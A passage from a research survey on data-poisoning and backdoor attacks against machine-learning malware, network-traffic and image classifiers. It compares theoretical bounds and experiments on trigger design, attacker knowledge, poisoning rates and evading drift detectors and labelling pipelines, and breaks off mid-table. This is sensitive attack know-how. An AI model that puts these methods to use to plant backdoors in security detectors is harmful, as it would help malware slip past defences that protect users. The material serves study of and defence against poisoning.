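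For the attack to succeed on Gaussian data, the trigger's length must grow in proportion to $\sqrt{\ln n}$, where $n$ is the number of training examples. Going from 100,000 examples to 10 million raises the required length by only about 18%. If the data do not vary at all in some direction, as with a feature that is always zero, an arbitrarily small trigger in that direction succeeds.

Here, an attack "succeeds" if, as $n$ grows, the errors on clean and triggered inputs stay within some constant multiple of a clean model's error. This is a weak standard because the constant could be very large.

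Wang and colleagues concluded that a larger trigger makes a better attack, but in their model the same shift appears in the training data and in the later inputs. Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, fixed the strength of the later trigger and varied only the strength $a$ of the one in training. This is closer to the position of an attacker who can exaggerate the trigger in uploaded files but has to keep it modest in working malware. For linear models trained with squared loss on roughly as many examples as features, the weight that the model learns to put on the trigger is approximately

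$$\frac{Aa}{B + Ca^2},$$

where $A$, $B$ and $C$ are positive constants. It rises until $a = \sqrt{B/C}$ and then falls. Past that point the poisoned examples are so easy to classify that the model needs only a small weight on the trigger to get them right. The same rise and fall appeared when Flynn and colleagues poisoned 5% of the training images for ResNet-18, a common image network. They confirmed the advice about direction too.

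The best strength for the training trigger depends on the poisoning rate, the spread of the company's data and how heavily its training penalises large weights. By the paper's formula, if the poisoning rate falls from 5% to 1%, the trigger should be about 2.2 times as strong. An outside attacker may be able to estimate the poisoning rate but usually can't see the other two quantities, and so could make the trigger too strong without knowing it.

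### How far a limited share of the data can move a detector

Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, studied a detector simple enough to analyse exactly. It stores the average of past network traffic, called the centroid, and raises an alarm for any input farther than a radius $r$ from it. It recalculates the centroid after each accepted input. An attacker who wants the detector to accept a particular malicious request can move the centroid towards that request by sending inputs just inside the radius, on the side nearest the request. This is targeted poisoning rather than a backdoor, because there is no trigger.

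The analysis assumes that the attacker knows the algorithm, the training data and the current centroid at every moment. It justifies this partly by the principle that security should not depend on keeping a method secret, and partly by the fact that anyone who can watch the same traffic can calculate nearly the same centroid.

Let $D$ be the distance that the centroid has moved towards the target, measured in radii. Suppose first that the attacker supplies all the new data. If the detector starts with $n$ inputs and never forgets any, then after $i$ poisoned inputs

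$$D \le \ln\left(1 + \frac{i}{n}\right).$$

If the detector keeps the weight of its history fixed at $n$ inputs, so that old data gradually lose influence, then $i$ poisoned inputs move the centroid by $D = i/n$ radii. With $n = 1{,}000$, moving it by five radii takes 5,000 poisoned inputs, compared with more than 147,000 if old data keep their full influence. Forgetting old data makes the detector easier to poison, but the detector needs to forget in order to follow drift.

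Real attackers usually share the channel with honest users. Suppose that each new input comes from the attacker with probability $\nu$. On average, one input then moves the centroid forward by $\nu/n$ through the attacker's contribution and back by $(1-\nu)D/n$ through the honest ones. The two effects balance at

$$D = \frac{\nu}{1-\nu},$$

and the expected displacement never exceeds this value, however long the attack lasts. An attacker with 5% of the traffic can move the centroid by about 0.05 radii. Moving it by two radii takes two thirds of the traffic.

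The cap requires honest traffic to stay centred where it was at the start, so it does not allow for drift. It also requires the detector to keep accepting honest inputs. If the centroid moves so far that it rejects many of them, they stop pulling it back. Kloft and Laskov therefore add a rule that restores a safe version and suspends learning whenever the false-alarm rate exceeds a limit $f$, which gives

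$$D \le \frac{\nu + f(1-\nu)}{(1-\nu)(1-f)}.$$

For a 5% share and a 1% limit on false alarms, the cap rises from 0.053 to 0.063 radii.

The attacker's share of the inputs is decisive here because every honest input also moves the centroid. In Manoj and Blum's theorem, only the number of poisoned examples mattered. Honest files seldom contain a well-chosen trigger, so almost nothing in the clean data counteracts a backdoor.

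### Attackers who react to each update

The guarantee for Wang and Feizi's temporal aggregation covers poison spread over time, but not an attacker who watches the model and adapts. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) calculates limits on what such an attacker can achieve against a model that changes after every example. Each example has a fixed probability of being poisoned. The attacker sees the model's entire history and picks the poison from an allowed set, such as all inputs below a certain size.

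Let $\ell(\theta)$ be the damage when the weights are $\theta$, let $z$ be the attacker's next choice, and let $\theta'$ be the weights after the update. For any function $\lambda$ of the weights, the average damage in the long run is at most

$$\sup_{\theta,\,z}\ \big(\ell(\theta) + \mathbb{E}[\lambda(\theta')] - \lambda(\theta)\big).$$

In the long run the distribution of the weights settles down, so $\lambda$ has the same average before and after an update and the last two terms cancel. This leaves the average damage, which can't be greater than the largest value of the whole expression. The bound holds for every $\lambda$ but may be too loose to be useful, so the main task is to find a $\lambda$ that makes it tight.

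Bose and colleagues computed a bound on the damage from poisoning for estimating an average and for linear classifiers. In image tests with 1% to 5% of the examples poisoned, every attack they tried did less damage than the bound allowed. They measured damage on ordinary inputs. The definition also allows measuring it on triggered inputs, but a company would have to know the trigger to calculate the bound.

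Most companies update their classifiers in rounds, a case Hu and Duan (2026) analysed in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*. In their analysis, each update fits the new batch of data while a penalty keeps the weights near their previous values. They assume the attacker knows the current model and the batch. The outcome over a long series of updates depends on how often and how strongly the attacker poisons the data, and on whether the poison shifts the data consistently or only adds noise.

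| Updates poisoned | Strength of each poisoning | Kind of poison | Does the model converge to the correct rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A constant share | Limited | Consistent shift | No guarantee |
| A constant share | Unlimited | Shift or noise | No guarantee |
| A fixed number | Unlimited | Shift or noise | Yes, if the company checks successive updates |
| A constant share | Limited | Noise only | Yes |

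The first row is the most worrying for a company that retrains because of drift. A consistent shift in a constant share of the batches looks statistically the same as a real change in the data, so an update rule that ignored the poisoned batches would also ignore real drift.

The check in the third row compares the last two updates to the weights and discards both if they look abnormal. If $K$ of $T$ updates are poisoned, the remaining error from the poison is then of the order of $K^2/T$. Ten poisoned updates among 1,000 therefore leave about a tenth as much error as ten among 100.

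Hu and Duan proved this for linear regression without drift, with an attacker who alters only the labels. They also assume that the clean data vary in every dimension in a constant share of the updates. That assumption rules out the empty dimensions that Manoj and Blum's backdoors use, so the guarantee has little bearing on a malware detector with many rarely used features.

### What the attacker has to know

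A worst-case guarantee covers every attacker who stays within its limits, so the company needn't guess what the attacker knows. Kloft and Laskov's cap applies to an attacker who reads the centroid after every input, so it also applies to one who can only guess where the centroid is, though it may greatly overstate what the second attacker could do. Similarly, when Hu and Duan show that no guarantee is possible, an outsider with little information might still fail.

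Existence proofs can assume an attacker who knows more than any real one. Manoj and Blum, for example, give their attacker the exact distribution of the data and the true classification rule, which nobody has, including the company. Their proof shows that such an attacker has a successful trigger available, but not that a real attacker could find it.

Manoj and Blum also proved that a random trigger works with high probability if the model has many more features than the data have dimensions, even when the attacker doesn't know which dimensions the data occupy. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any small set of directions, so it lies mostly outside the dimensions that ordinary data occupy.

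*Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) proves that a single poisoned example can be enough for a backdoor attack, even if the attacker knows only general facts, chiefly the range of the inputs and outputs, the size of the training set and the learning algorithm. For some models the attacker needs a little more, such as query access to the poisoned model in linear regression. Earlier proofs for a single poisoned example assumed that the attacker knew all the training data or their exact distribution, and Wang and colleagues had left open whether an attack can succeed when the poisoning rate shrinks towards zero.

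To make up for limited knowledge, this attacker needs a single example that outweighs all the clean ones along its direction. The proof therefore requires a larger example as the training set grows, although much smaller examples worked in experiments. The attacker must also be free to push the features in a random direction, both in the poisoned example and in every later input. A malware author can rarely do that, because many features depend on one another and the program still has to run. A company that discards extreme values might also discard the example, a possibility that Peinemann and colleagues deliberately left out of their analysis.

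## Malware experiments that take away the attacker's knowledge step by step

Malware authors seldom have the freedom assumed in the proofs. Severi and colleagues measured how much each limit on knowledge and control weakens a backdoor attack. They started with an attacker who knew everything about the detector and could change any feature, then removed knowledge and control in stages. Several later studies reuse their list of editable features or their methods for choosing a trigger.

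### The detectors and the five attackers

Severi and colleagues trained two malware detectors on EMBER's 600,000 labelled files, half of them malicious, and tested them on another 200,000. A file counted as malicious only if at least 40 antivirus engines on VirusTotal had flagged it, so the collection leaves out borderline malware. One detector, built with LightGBM, combined 100 small decision trees, and the other, EmberNN, was a four-layer neural network. Before any poisoning, LightGBM missed 1.7% of the malicious test files and EmberNN missed 1.1%.

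The attack was clean-label. Severi and colleagues report the percentage of malware carrying the trigger that the detector still caught, so the figures start at 100% and a lower figure means a stronger attack.

Severi and colleagues used five basic attackers. The unrestricted attacker knows the training data and the model and can change any feature, but only to values that already occur in benign training files. The data-limited attacker sees a fraction of the training data. The transfer attacker has no access to the model and has to build a surrogate, while the black-box attacker can query the model but can't look inside it. The constrained attacker can change only features that a tool can edit in a real program without breaking it. Other attackers combine some of these limits. All the attackers know the complete list of features.

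### How feature attribution guides the choice of trigger

To choose a trigger, the attacker needs some idea of which features the detector relies on. Severi and colleagues used SHAP, a method that divides a model's output for one file among the file's features:

$$s(x) = \phi_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{M} \phi_j(x).$$

Here $s(x)$ is the detector's score for file $x$ before conversion to a probability, $\phi_0$ is a baseline, $M$ is the number of features and $\phi_j(x)$ is the contribution of feature $j$. A positive contribution pushes the detector towards "malicious" and a negative one towards "benign". The sum of a feature's contributions over many files shows how heavily the model relies on that feature and in which direction it pushes the score. SHAP works for any type of model. One version needs only queries to the model but takes much more computing time.

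Severi and colleagues used the contributions in two ways. Their independent strategy selects the most influential features and gives each one a value that is rare or only weakly indicates whether a file is malicious. Clean data then does little to counteract the poison, which fits the theoretical advice to place a trigger where ordinary inputs seldom occur. The disadvantage is that the poisoned files look odd, because once three or four features are set, no genuine file has the same combination of values.

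The combined strategy picks features and values together, using combinations that real benign programs already have, so even a 32-feature trigger occurs in hundreds or thousands of genuine files. This makes the poison much harder to filter out, but the attack tends to be weaker on LightGBM if the trigger is short. With eight features and 1% poisoning, LightGBM detected 24% of triggered malware under the combined strategy, compared with 3% under the best independent one.

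### Less knowledge of the model and the data

Longer triggers worked much better for the unrestricted attacker. At 1% poisoning with the best independent strategy, LightGBM detected 40% of triggered malware when the trigger used four features, 2.8% with eight and 0.02% with sixteen. Even the sixteen-feature trigger used less than 1% of the 2,351 features.

The data-limited attacker had 20% of the training set, or 120,000 files, and used the same type of model as the target. With a 16-feature trigger, the detection rate differed by only about four percentage points from that of the same attack computed on all the data, perhaps because the attacker only needs to know roughly which features matter and which values are unusual, and 120,000 files are enough to estimate this.

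The attack weakened more when the attacker had no access to the model. The transfer attacker used the combined strategy to compute a 16-feature trigger on an EmberNN surrogate, then used it against LightGBM. Detection fell by about 82 percentage points, so LightGBM still caught about 18% of the triggered malware. When the attacker had full knowledge, LightGBM caught only 0.06% with the same strategy and trigger length. The attack also transferred from a LightGBM surrogate to EmberNN.

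An attack with an 82% success rate is still dangerous, but the attacker had a good surrogate, with the same features as the target and no limit on its training data. Suciu and colleagues found that hidden features were among the greatest obstacles for a poisoning attacker. Severi and colleagues never hid any features, which they name as a limitation of their work.

### Less leverage

The constrained attacker has to put the trigger into real Windows programs. EMBER's software computes 2,316 of its features by hashing items such as text strings into a fixed number of counters, which an attacker can't easily set to chosen values. Some of the other 35 features depend on each other. For example, adding a writable section to a program also raises its total number of sections. Severi and colleagues removed these dependent features and kept 17 that their editing tool could set.

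With these 17 features and 1% poisoning, a surrogate attacker reduced detection to 54.5% on LightGBM and 56.8% on EmberNN. An attacker who could only query LightGBM did somewhat better, reducing it to 44.6%. Even attackers who knew a lot about the detector could therefore hide only about half of the malware.

Editing real files reduces the attacker's options further. Severi and colleagues tried to put a trigger for LightGBM into 100 benign and 100 malicious programs and ran the results in a sandbox, an isolated environment for observing what a program does. Their tool could not add the trigger to 25 of the benign programs, mostly because a file was already larger than the size the trigger required. The other 75 still counted as benign. Only 47 of the malicious programs still behaved maliciously with the trigger in place. The detection rates above don't include these losses. If surviving the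 edit and evading detection are independent, the query-only attacker could hide about 26% of existing malware (47% of 55%). An attacker who writes new malware can design it to suit the trigger, so the loss may be smaller in practice.

The restriction weakened the attack less for PDF documents. In a collection of 10,000 PDFs, the attacker could edit 30 of 135 features (22%), compared with 0.7% of the features in EMBER. At 1.5% poisoning, the detector caught 21% of triggered malicious documents on average, though results varied a lot at lower rates. For Android apps, the attacker could only add features, such as requested permissions, and computed a 30-feature trigger on a surrogate model. At 2% poisoning, detection fell to 43%.

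### Testing whether leverage matters more than knowledge

Comparing the transfer attacker's 82-point drop with the roughly 45-point drop that remained after the restriction to 17 features doesn't establish that leverage matters more than knowledge of the model, because the two runs may have used different strategies. The eight-feature attack also had a much shorter trigger than either of them. A fairer test holds the strategy fixed and compares triggers of nearly equal length. The table does this for LightGBM at 1% poisoning, using figures from different parts of Severi and colleagues' work.

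| What the attacker knows | Strategy | Detection with any 16 features | Detection with the 17 editable features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model and all data | Independent | 0.02% | 55.8% |
| Whole model and all data | Combined | 0.06% | 83.2% |
| 20% of the data, same model type | Independent | About 4% | No result |
| Surrogate of another type | Combined | About 18% | No result |
| Surrogate of another type | "Most effective" for transfer | No result | 54.5% |
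| Queries only | Independent | No result | 44.6% |
| Surrogate of another type, 20% of the data | Combined | No result | About 89% |

Under the independent strategy, restricting the attacker to editable features weakened the attack by 56 points, while taking away 80% of the data weakened it by about four. Under the combined strategy, the restriction weakened it by 83 points and taking away the model by about 18. The claim therefore holds for LightGBM by a wide margin. The number of features is almost the same in both columns, so the restriction weakens the attack mainly because the 17 editable features have less influence on the detector than the best 16 of all 2,351.

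When leverage was low, knowledge seemed to make little difference. Without the combined strategy, the results for attackers with full access, with a surrogate and with only queries were all between 45% and 56%. Their order isn't reliable. Severi and colleagues describe the query-only attacker as slightly weaker than the one with full access, yet the table's full-access figure, which comes from their defence tests, is 11 points worse for the attacker.

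The attacker in the bottom row had a surrogate, a fifth of the data and 17 features, and reduced detection by only about 11 points. With full knowledge, the combined strategy reduced detection by only 17 points on the same features, so most of the weakness came from choosing a stealthy trigger rather than from limited knowledge.

The evidence from EmberNN is less clear. Under the combined strategy, restricting the trigger to editable features raised detection from 11% to 85%, much as it did for LightGBM. But with an independent trigger made of rare values, the restriction raised detection only from 33.5% to 41%. Freely chosen features helped less there because a 16-feature trigger was too short to work well against the network. With 128 features, the same attack lowered detection to 1.6%.

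### Making up for ignorance with more files

An attacker who can't improve the trigger can still upload more files. When the weakest attacker raised the poisoning rate from 1% to 4%, or from 6,000 poisoned files to 24,000, the drop in detection grew from about 11 to about 40 points. An attacker with a surrogate and a bolder strategy caused a slightly larger drop with 6,000 files.

Poisoning more of the training data also compensated for having fewer editable features. According to Severi and colleagues, an attacker with 17 editable features and 2% poisoning did about as well against LightGBM as the unrestricted attacker with 1%. They were presumably comparing it with one of the shorter unrestricted triggers, since an unrestricted trigger of 16 features had already reduced detection to almost zero.

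Poisoning more files sometimes made the attack on the neural network, EmberNN, less effective. With a 16-feature independent trigger, EmberNN detected 21% of triggered malware at 0.5% poisoning, 37% at 1% and 54% at 2%. These are averages over five runs, and the same pattern appeared with rare trigger values and with 32 features. Under the combined strategy, detection stayed near 11% at all three rates. Severi and colleagues note that trigger size mattered more than the amount of poison on EmberNN, but they don't explain why more poison would improve detection.

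### A backdoor for one family of malware

The attacks described so far were meant to hide any malware that carried the trigger. In *Jigsaw Puzzle*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2022) point out that malware authors have little reason to protect anyone else's programs. The researchers designed a backdoor that works only when the trigger appears together with characteristics that one author's malware already shares. This attack leaves a smaller trace in the model, because the model should still classify most malware with the trigger as malicious.

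The attacker looks for a trigger $m$ that makes the following sum as small as possible:

$$\lambda_1 \ell_{\text{own}} + \lambda_2 \ell_{\text{other}} + \lambda_3 \ell_{\text{benign}} + \lambda_4 \|m\|_1.$$

The first term is large if the attacker's own malware fails to pass as benign with the trigger. The second is large if other people's malware passes, and the third if triggered benign apps look malicious. The last term counts the features in the trigger, and the $\lambda$s set the relative importance of the four aims. Since the trigger and the poisoned model depend on each other, the attacker trains a local model and alternates between improving the trigger and improving the model.

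The experiments used 149,534 Android apps, including 14,775 malicious ones from 400 families. The target was a small neural network with one hidden layer of 1,024 units, trained on 10,000 features. The poisoning rate was 0.1%, or about 100 apps. When the attacker had full knowledge, the attack hid 74% to 98% of the chosen malware in ten families. Yang, Chen and colleagues then limited the attacker's knowledge for three of the families, and separately tested triggers that they could build into real apps.

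| Attack success rate | Mobisec | Leadbolt | Tencentprotect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full knowledge | 97.9% | 92.7% | 95.4% |
| 10% of the training data | 95.0% | 75.0% | 49.4% |
| 20% of the training data | 92.9% | 77.7% | 90.6% |
| Smaller local model (32 units) | 95.0% | 98.5% | 90.0% |
| Larger local model (2,048 units) | 99.2% | 94.7% | 96.8% |
| Trigger built from real app code | 92.5% | 79.1% | 92.0% |

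A local model of the wrong size barely affected the success rate, but it did affect the backdoor's selectivity, which was supposed to make the attack hard to notice. For Leadbolt, the trigger hid 9% of other families' malware when the attacker knew the architecture and 66% when the local model was too small.

Limited data reduced the attack's success more here than in Severi and colleagues' test. With 10% of the data, success against Tencentprotect fell by 46 percentage points. That family closely resembles other malware, so the attacker probably needs many examples to find what sets it apart. Leadbolt's losses look more like an effect of trigger length, because the trigger had only four to six features in its three weakest results and 18 or more in the others. Some of the smaller differences mean little, because Mobisec has only 48 apps and each one changes the success rate by at least two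 percentage points.

The effect of leverage is almost the reverse of the result on EMBER. Building the trigger from real code weakened the attack by only 3 to 14 points. Yang, Chen and colleagues built it by inserting pieces of code from benign apps, which let them control 2,171 of the 10,000 features, though each piece could also change features they had not chosen. An attacker who can edit a fifth of the features apparently has enough good ones to choose from, so knowledge of the data limits the attack more. Severi and colleagues' finding that leverage matters most may therefore apply mainly to detectors whose features are very hard to edit.

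A company that updates its detector will often have seen older malware from the attacker. Yang, Chen and colleagues simulated this by including about two thirds of the chosen family's apps in the target model's training data, correctly labelled and without the trigger. The attack's success rate stayed at 88% or more for all three families. But they split the apps at random instead of by date, so the test doesn't show how drift between updates would affect the attack.

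### Choosing trigger values and files to poison

Attackers with the same knowledge, trigger features and number of poisoned files can still get very different results. In *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors*, Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues (2026) fixed the trigger features and varied only their values. They used LightGBM with 1% poisoning, first on a fifth of the labelled training files in EMBER 2018 and then on a fifth of the labelled training files for 64-bit Windows programs in EMBER 2024. The trigger had 17 features in EMBER 2018 and 19 in EMBER 2024. The attacker had full access to the clean model.

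They also varied whether the attacker poisoned benign files at random or chose ones whose features resembled those of malware.

| Trigger values | EMBER 2018, random files | EMBER 2018, malware-like files | EMBER 2024, random files | EMBER 2024, malware-like files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rarest values | 77.7% | 97.9% | 15.7% | 99.1% |
| High values (95th percentile) | 45.6% | 93.7% | 9.7% | 92.7% |
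| Severi and colleagues' combined strategy | 46.9% | 86.9% | 7.2% | 72.3% |
| Values typical of benign files | 5.8% | 42.7% | 2.7% | 67.2% |

The choice of files had a large effect, particularly on EMBER 2024, where it raised the success rate of the rarest values from 16% to 99%. A benign file that looks like malware, unlike an ordinary one, pushes the model to use the trigger, because the trigger is one of the few signs that the file belongs in the benign class.

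In the earlier figures for 17 editable features, low leverage seemed to limit the attacker to hiding about half of the malware. A better choice of files largely removes that limit without adding features or poison. To make that choice, the attacker must know the feature space and have some malware for comparison, so knowledge of features can compensate for low leverage, at least in these calculations. Utomo and colleagues changed lists of features and did not edit any programs, so they did not check whether enough malware-like benign programs could carry the trigger.

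Comparisons between studies can be imprecise. With the same kind of independent trigger and randomly chosen files, Utomo and colleagues reported a 70% success rate on EMBER 2018, while Severi and colleagues reported 44% on the older EMBER. Even within the new study, results from three repetitions with the rarest values and random files had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points on EMBER 2018.

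The most effective values were also the easiest to detect. A standard filter for unusual files found all the poisoned files with the rarest values. When the attacker used high but less extreme values and malware-like files, the filter found 6% of the poison on EMBER 2018 and 29% on EMBER 2024. Without filtering, this version of the attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time. An attacker who expects screening would therefore give up a few percentage points of success for a much better chance of getting the poison into the training set.

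### Making benign files that look like malware

Suitable benign files may be scarce, and finding them requires knowledge of the feature space. In *RAMP*, Xin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoid both problems by having the attacker modify harmless programs, without changing what they do, until the current detector gives them a high malware score. The attacker then adds the trigger. The attacker knows nothing about the detector's architecture or weights but can query it and see numerical scores.

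Xin and colleagues targeted MalConv and MalConvGCG, two neural networks that read a program's raw bytes instead of a list of measured features. They fine-tuned publicly released versions of both on 32,000 files. This is one of the few malware experiments in which the attacker studies the current version of a detector and the backdoor appears in the next version.

At 1% poisoning, or 320 files, a trigger in ordinary benign files succeeded against MalConv 5.5% of the time. Using ten times as many ordinary files raised the success rate to only 31%. With the altered files, 1% poisoning succeeded 65% or 73% of the time on average, depending on where the program was changed. For MalConv, query access therefore raised the success rate more than a tenfold increase in the number of poisoned files did.

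MalConvGCG was much harder to poison. At 1% poisoning, the average rose from 10% to 14%, which is well within the variation between runs. At 10% poisoning, it rose from 27% to 38% or 46%. The MalConv results also varied, with a standard deviation of about 20 points over five runs at 1% poisoning. One run that Xin and colleagues used for their defence tests reached 95%, so judging the attack by that run alone would overestimate it.

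MalConvGCG's greater resistance depended on the trigger, which in these runs was a random sequence of bytes. Xin and colleagues also tested PBA, an earlier attack that searches for an effective trigger by querying the detector. At 1% poisoning, PBA succeeded against MalConvGCG 65% of the time with ordinary files and more than 99% of the time with altered ones.

Whoever labelled the altered files still had to judge them benign. Xin and colleagues submitted 100 of each kind to VirusTotal, where an average of about 0.5 engines flagged each file. Only 1% of the files were flagged by at least five engines, a threshold at which EMBER 2024 counts a file as malicious. When the researchers started the changes from pieces of real malware, 97% of the files reached that threshold and the backdoor failed. The attack exploits the fact that one detector can classify a file as malicious while antivirus engines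 classify it as harmless.

The number of queries is a serious practical obstacle. The search ran for 50 rounds with 20 candidates in each, so it needed about 1,000 scores per file and at least 320,000 for the poisoned set. Many commercial products show customers only a verdict, and a vendor could notice so many similar submissions. Xin and colleagues did not test the attack with fewer queries or without numerical scores.

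### Getting past a drift detector as well

Some companies use a second model, called a drift detector, to find files that differ from the classifier's training data. Analysts inspect the most unusual ones, and the company adds them to the next training set. In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) counted an attack as successful only if the classifier labeled the triggered malware benign and the drift detector did not select it for inspection. The detector usually selected the 500 most unusual files.

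The attacker knew 10% of the initial training data and tried three surrogate models. One was an ordinary neural network for classifying malware. The other two were autoencoders, which compress each file into a short list of numbers and try to reconstruct the file from it. In most of the poisoning tests, the company's drift detectors also used autoencoders. One detector, CADE, measured how far a compressed file was from the centre of each class.

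Against CADE on Android apps, the ordinary network produced much better triggers than the autoencoder surrogates did, even though the autoencoders were more like the target. The autoencoders' triggers were meant to place files at the centre of the benign class. According to Yang, Lie and Papernot, that area became crowded when the company retrained on many poisoned files. The new autoencoder had to keep the files apart to reconstruct them, so it moved triggered files away from the centre, which made them look unusual.

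This would also explain why more poison could reduce the attack's overall success. The measurements only partly support this explanation. When the smaller autoencoder was both surrogate and target on Windows files, the average distance of triggered malware from the benign centre rose from 1.15 to 2.33 as the number of poisoned files increased from 100 to 1,000. With a larger autoencoder as the target, the distance fell slightly, from 0.63 to 0.59. Crowding therefore seems to affect mainly detectors with little room in their compressed representation.

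It is less clear how much the poisoning contributed. Yang, Lie and Papernot used the same file changes for the backdoor and for evasion without poisoning. The largest changes to Windows files fooled an unpoisoned classifier between 96% and 100% of the time. They fooled the poisoned classifier about as often, so nearly all of that success was ordinary evasion. The attack success rate excludes files that already fool a clean model, which left almost no files on which the backdoor could succeed.

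Poisoning helped more when the changes were smaller. On Android apps with 50 added features, attacks on the classifier succeeded about 72% of the time without poisoning and 87% with 4,000 poisoned apps. The poisoned apps made up nearly 5% of the training set, and the update contained no new files from anyone else. In a real update, new files from other sources would dilute the poison and might also change which files the drift detector flags as unusual.

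### Getting malware into the training set with the wrong label

The clean-label attackers above use benign files because they can't choose labels. Mislabelled malware could be far more potent, and a labelling system sometimes produces it even when the attacker has no access to the system. Košťál and Jureček (2026), in *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, simulated a company that labels new files with an independent classifier. The new files included malware that automatic tools had altered to evade a detector trained on EMBER. The experiment used no trigger, so it was not a backdoor attack in the sense used here, but it shows how much depends on the labels.

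Before poisoning, 26.1% of the altered malware evaded a detector trained on files from 17 malware families. When altered malware labelled "benign" made up 0.5% of the training data, the share rose to 92.8%. The detector's performance on ordinary test files hardly changed.

Košťál and Jureček then varied the share of altered files that had the wrong label. When it was 10% or less, adding the files usually made the detector better at catching such malware, because most of the new examples were labelled correctly. At 20% or more, the detector became worse. In a more varied collection, where 72.9% of the altered malware evaded the detector before any files were added, adding them still helped when 20% of the labels were wrong. This collection is probably the better guide, since the detector trained on the 17 families found only 28% of the malware in it.

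An attacker in this position mainly needs to know whether the altered files will also fool the company's labelling system. Košťál and Jureček cite earlier tests of one of their tools, AMG, in which altered malware evaded the EMBER detector 54% of the time but commercial antivirus products only about 2% of the time. If the company took its labels from products like those, most of the attacker's uploads would be labelled correctly and would improve the next detector.

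An attacker can also work directly on the labelling step. In *Weaponizing Ground Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) assumed an attacker who knows nothing about the detector, its features or its training data, and can only submit files to antivirus engines and see the verdicts. With very little poison, they got several kinds of detector to misclassify most of the files they had chosen in advance. This is targeted poisoning, again without a trigger. The attacker did not need information about the detector because the antivirus verdicts gave detailed feedback about the labelling step.

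## Experiments in which the attacker never uses the target model

An attacker who can't query the target classifier may be only slightly less successful than one who can. On EMBER, an attacker limited to a surrogate of a different type still hid most triggered malware when free to change any feature. In several experiments on network traffic, images and text, the attacker never uses the target, and success depends more on what the attacker knows about the data.

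### Choosing a trigger for a network monitor

*Poisoning Network Flow Classifiers* compares attackers who query the target with attackers who don't. Giorgio Severi, lead author on the EMBER experiments, wrote it with a partly different team. Its classifiers use records from Zeek, a widely used monitoring tool that logs the ports, protocol, duration, packets and bytes of every connection. Software groups each internal machine's connections by destination port and 30-second window, then calculates counts, sums, minimums and maximums for each group, which serves as one example.

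The researchers used three public datasets. The main one, CTU-13 Neris, contains about nine million connections from a university network where some machines belonged to a botnet, a group of infected computers controlled by one attacker. CIC IDS 2018 contains traffic from two other malware packages, Zeus and Ares. CIC ISCX 2016 contains ordinary chat, video and file transfers. In that dataset, the attacker wanted video to be classified as chat or as a file transfer, as an employee might to get around a ban on an application. The researchers trained a gradient boosting model like LightGBM and a neural network on each dataset.

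The attack is clean-label, and the attacker can add connections but can't remove or change existing ones. In the botnet case, the attacker ranks the features by importance and takes the top eight. The attacker sets each one to its 95th percentile for malicious traffic, then searches their own recordings for the malicious example closest to these values. The consecutive connections that produced this example become the trigger. While the company is collecting data, software under the attacker's control makes the same connections in the same order alongside benign traffic. After the update, the infected machines make them too. Because the trigger consists of real connections, its ports, protocols and packet counts are consistent with one another.

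The attackers differed only in how they chose the features. One used SHAP, the attribution method from the EMBER experiments, which may need many queries to the target. Another fitted a decision tree to their own data and looked at which features the tree relied on, without querying the target. As a baseline, a third picked eight features at random.

On the botnet traffic, the decision tree gave the best results on average against both classifiers, and of the two criteria tried for building it, entropy worked better. With this ranking, the attack succeeded up to 70% of the time against the gradient boosting model at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, and 95% of the time at 1%. SHAP, which requires querying the target, worked well in some cases, especially for disguising video, but was no better on average. Random choice occasionally selected useful features but was worse overall. An attacker apparently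 needs to know roughly which features separate the two classes, and can learn this about as well from a sample of labelled traffic as from the target.

The attacker's sample was very good, though. The Neris recordings cover three periods. The researchers trained the classifiers on two of them and split the third between the test set (85%) and the attacker (15%). The attacker therefore designed the trigger with traffic from the same capture as the traffic it later had to disguise. A real attacker has to prepare the poison before the update and use the trigger on traffic that doesn't exist yet, and an outsider would also have trouble getting labelled recordings from inside the network. The comparison between rankings is probably still fair, since all the attackers had the same sample, but the success rates may be too high.

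Results also varied a lot from run to run. Some runs succeeded and others largely failed, partly because the triggers differed in length and those with more connections tended to work better. To make the trigger less conspicuous, the researchers removed every connection that the eight chosen values didn't require. They also tested an even shorter version, in which a statistical model of the attacker's traffic filled in the remaining details of each connection. At poisoning rates of 0.5% or more, all three versions still succeeded over 80% of the time against the gradient boosting model. Against the neural network, the full trigger succeeded about 70% of the time, the shortened one about 40%, and the shortest over 70%.

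The results on the other two datasets were similar, with SHAP and the decision tree performing about equally well. These figures are rougher, particularly for the chat and video data, where a poisoning rate of 0.1% would have meant a single poisoned example.

A change in how the company measured traffic lowered the attack's success rate much more than the loss of query access did. The researchers replaced the counts and sums with an autoencoder's compressed description of the connections. The attack then succeeded only 6.6% of the time at a poisoning rate of 1%, and 63% at a rate of 10%. The trigger took up 50 connections in every block of 100, because shorter triggers worked poorly. The block format changed along with the features, so the autoencoder may not account for the whole difference. An attacker who didn't know which kind of features the company used would have little idea whether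 a poisoning rate of 1% was enough.

### Hiding the features

The attackers on network traffic knew how the company turned connections into features, which they needed to know to fit a decision tree. Suciu and colleagues tested what happens without that knowledge. They used their FAIL model to limit an attack called StingRay one dimension at a time. StingRay is a targeted poisoning attack, in which the attacker tries to get one particular input misclassified, such as an existing malicious app, without using a trigger.

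The attacker starts with benign apps that resemble the malicious app and gives each about ten of the malicious app's features. The attacker adds these apps to a surrogate's training data until the surrogate classifies the malicious app as benign, then releases them. The target in the malware experiments was Drebin, an Android malware detector that uses a linear model with 545,333 features. The attacker could poison up to 425 apps, about 0.5% of the training set. Suciu and colleagues simulated 1,717 attacks and retrained the detector from scratch.

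They also attacked a neural network that sorts small photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard dataset, into ten classes. They updated an already trained network with a few batches of 32 images, and tried poisoning 4, 16 or all 32 images in each batch. They chose 100 photographs as targets.

The table covers only attacks that the attacker launched because they had worked on the surrogate, and it gives the share of these that succeeded on the real target.

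| What was limited | Image attacker | Success | Malware attacker | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
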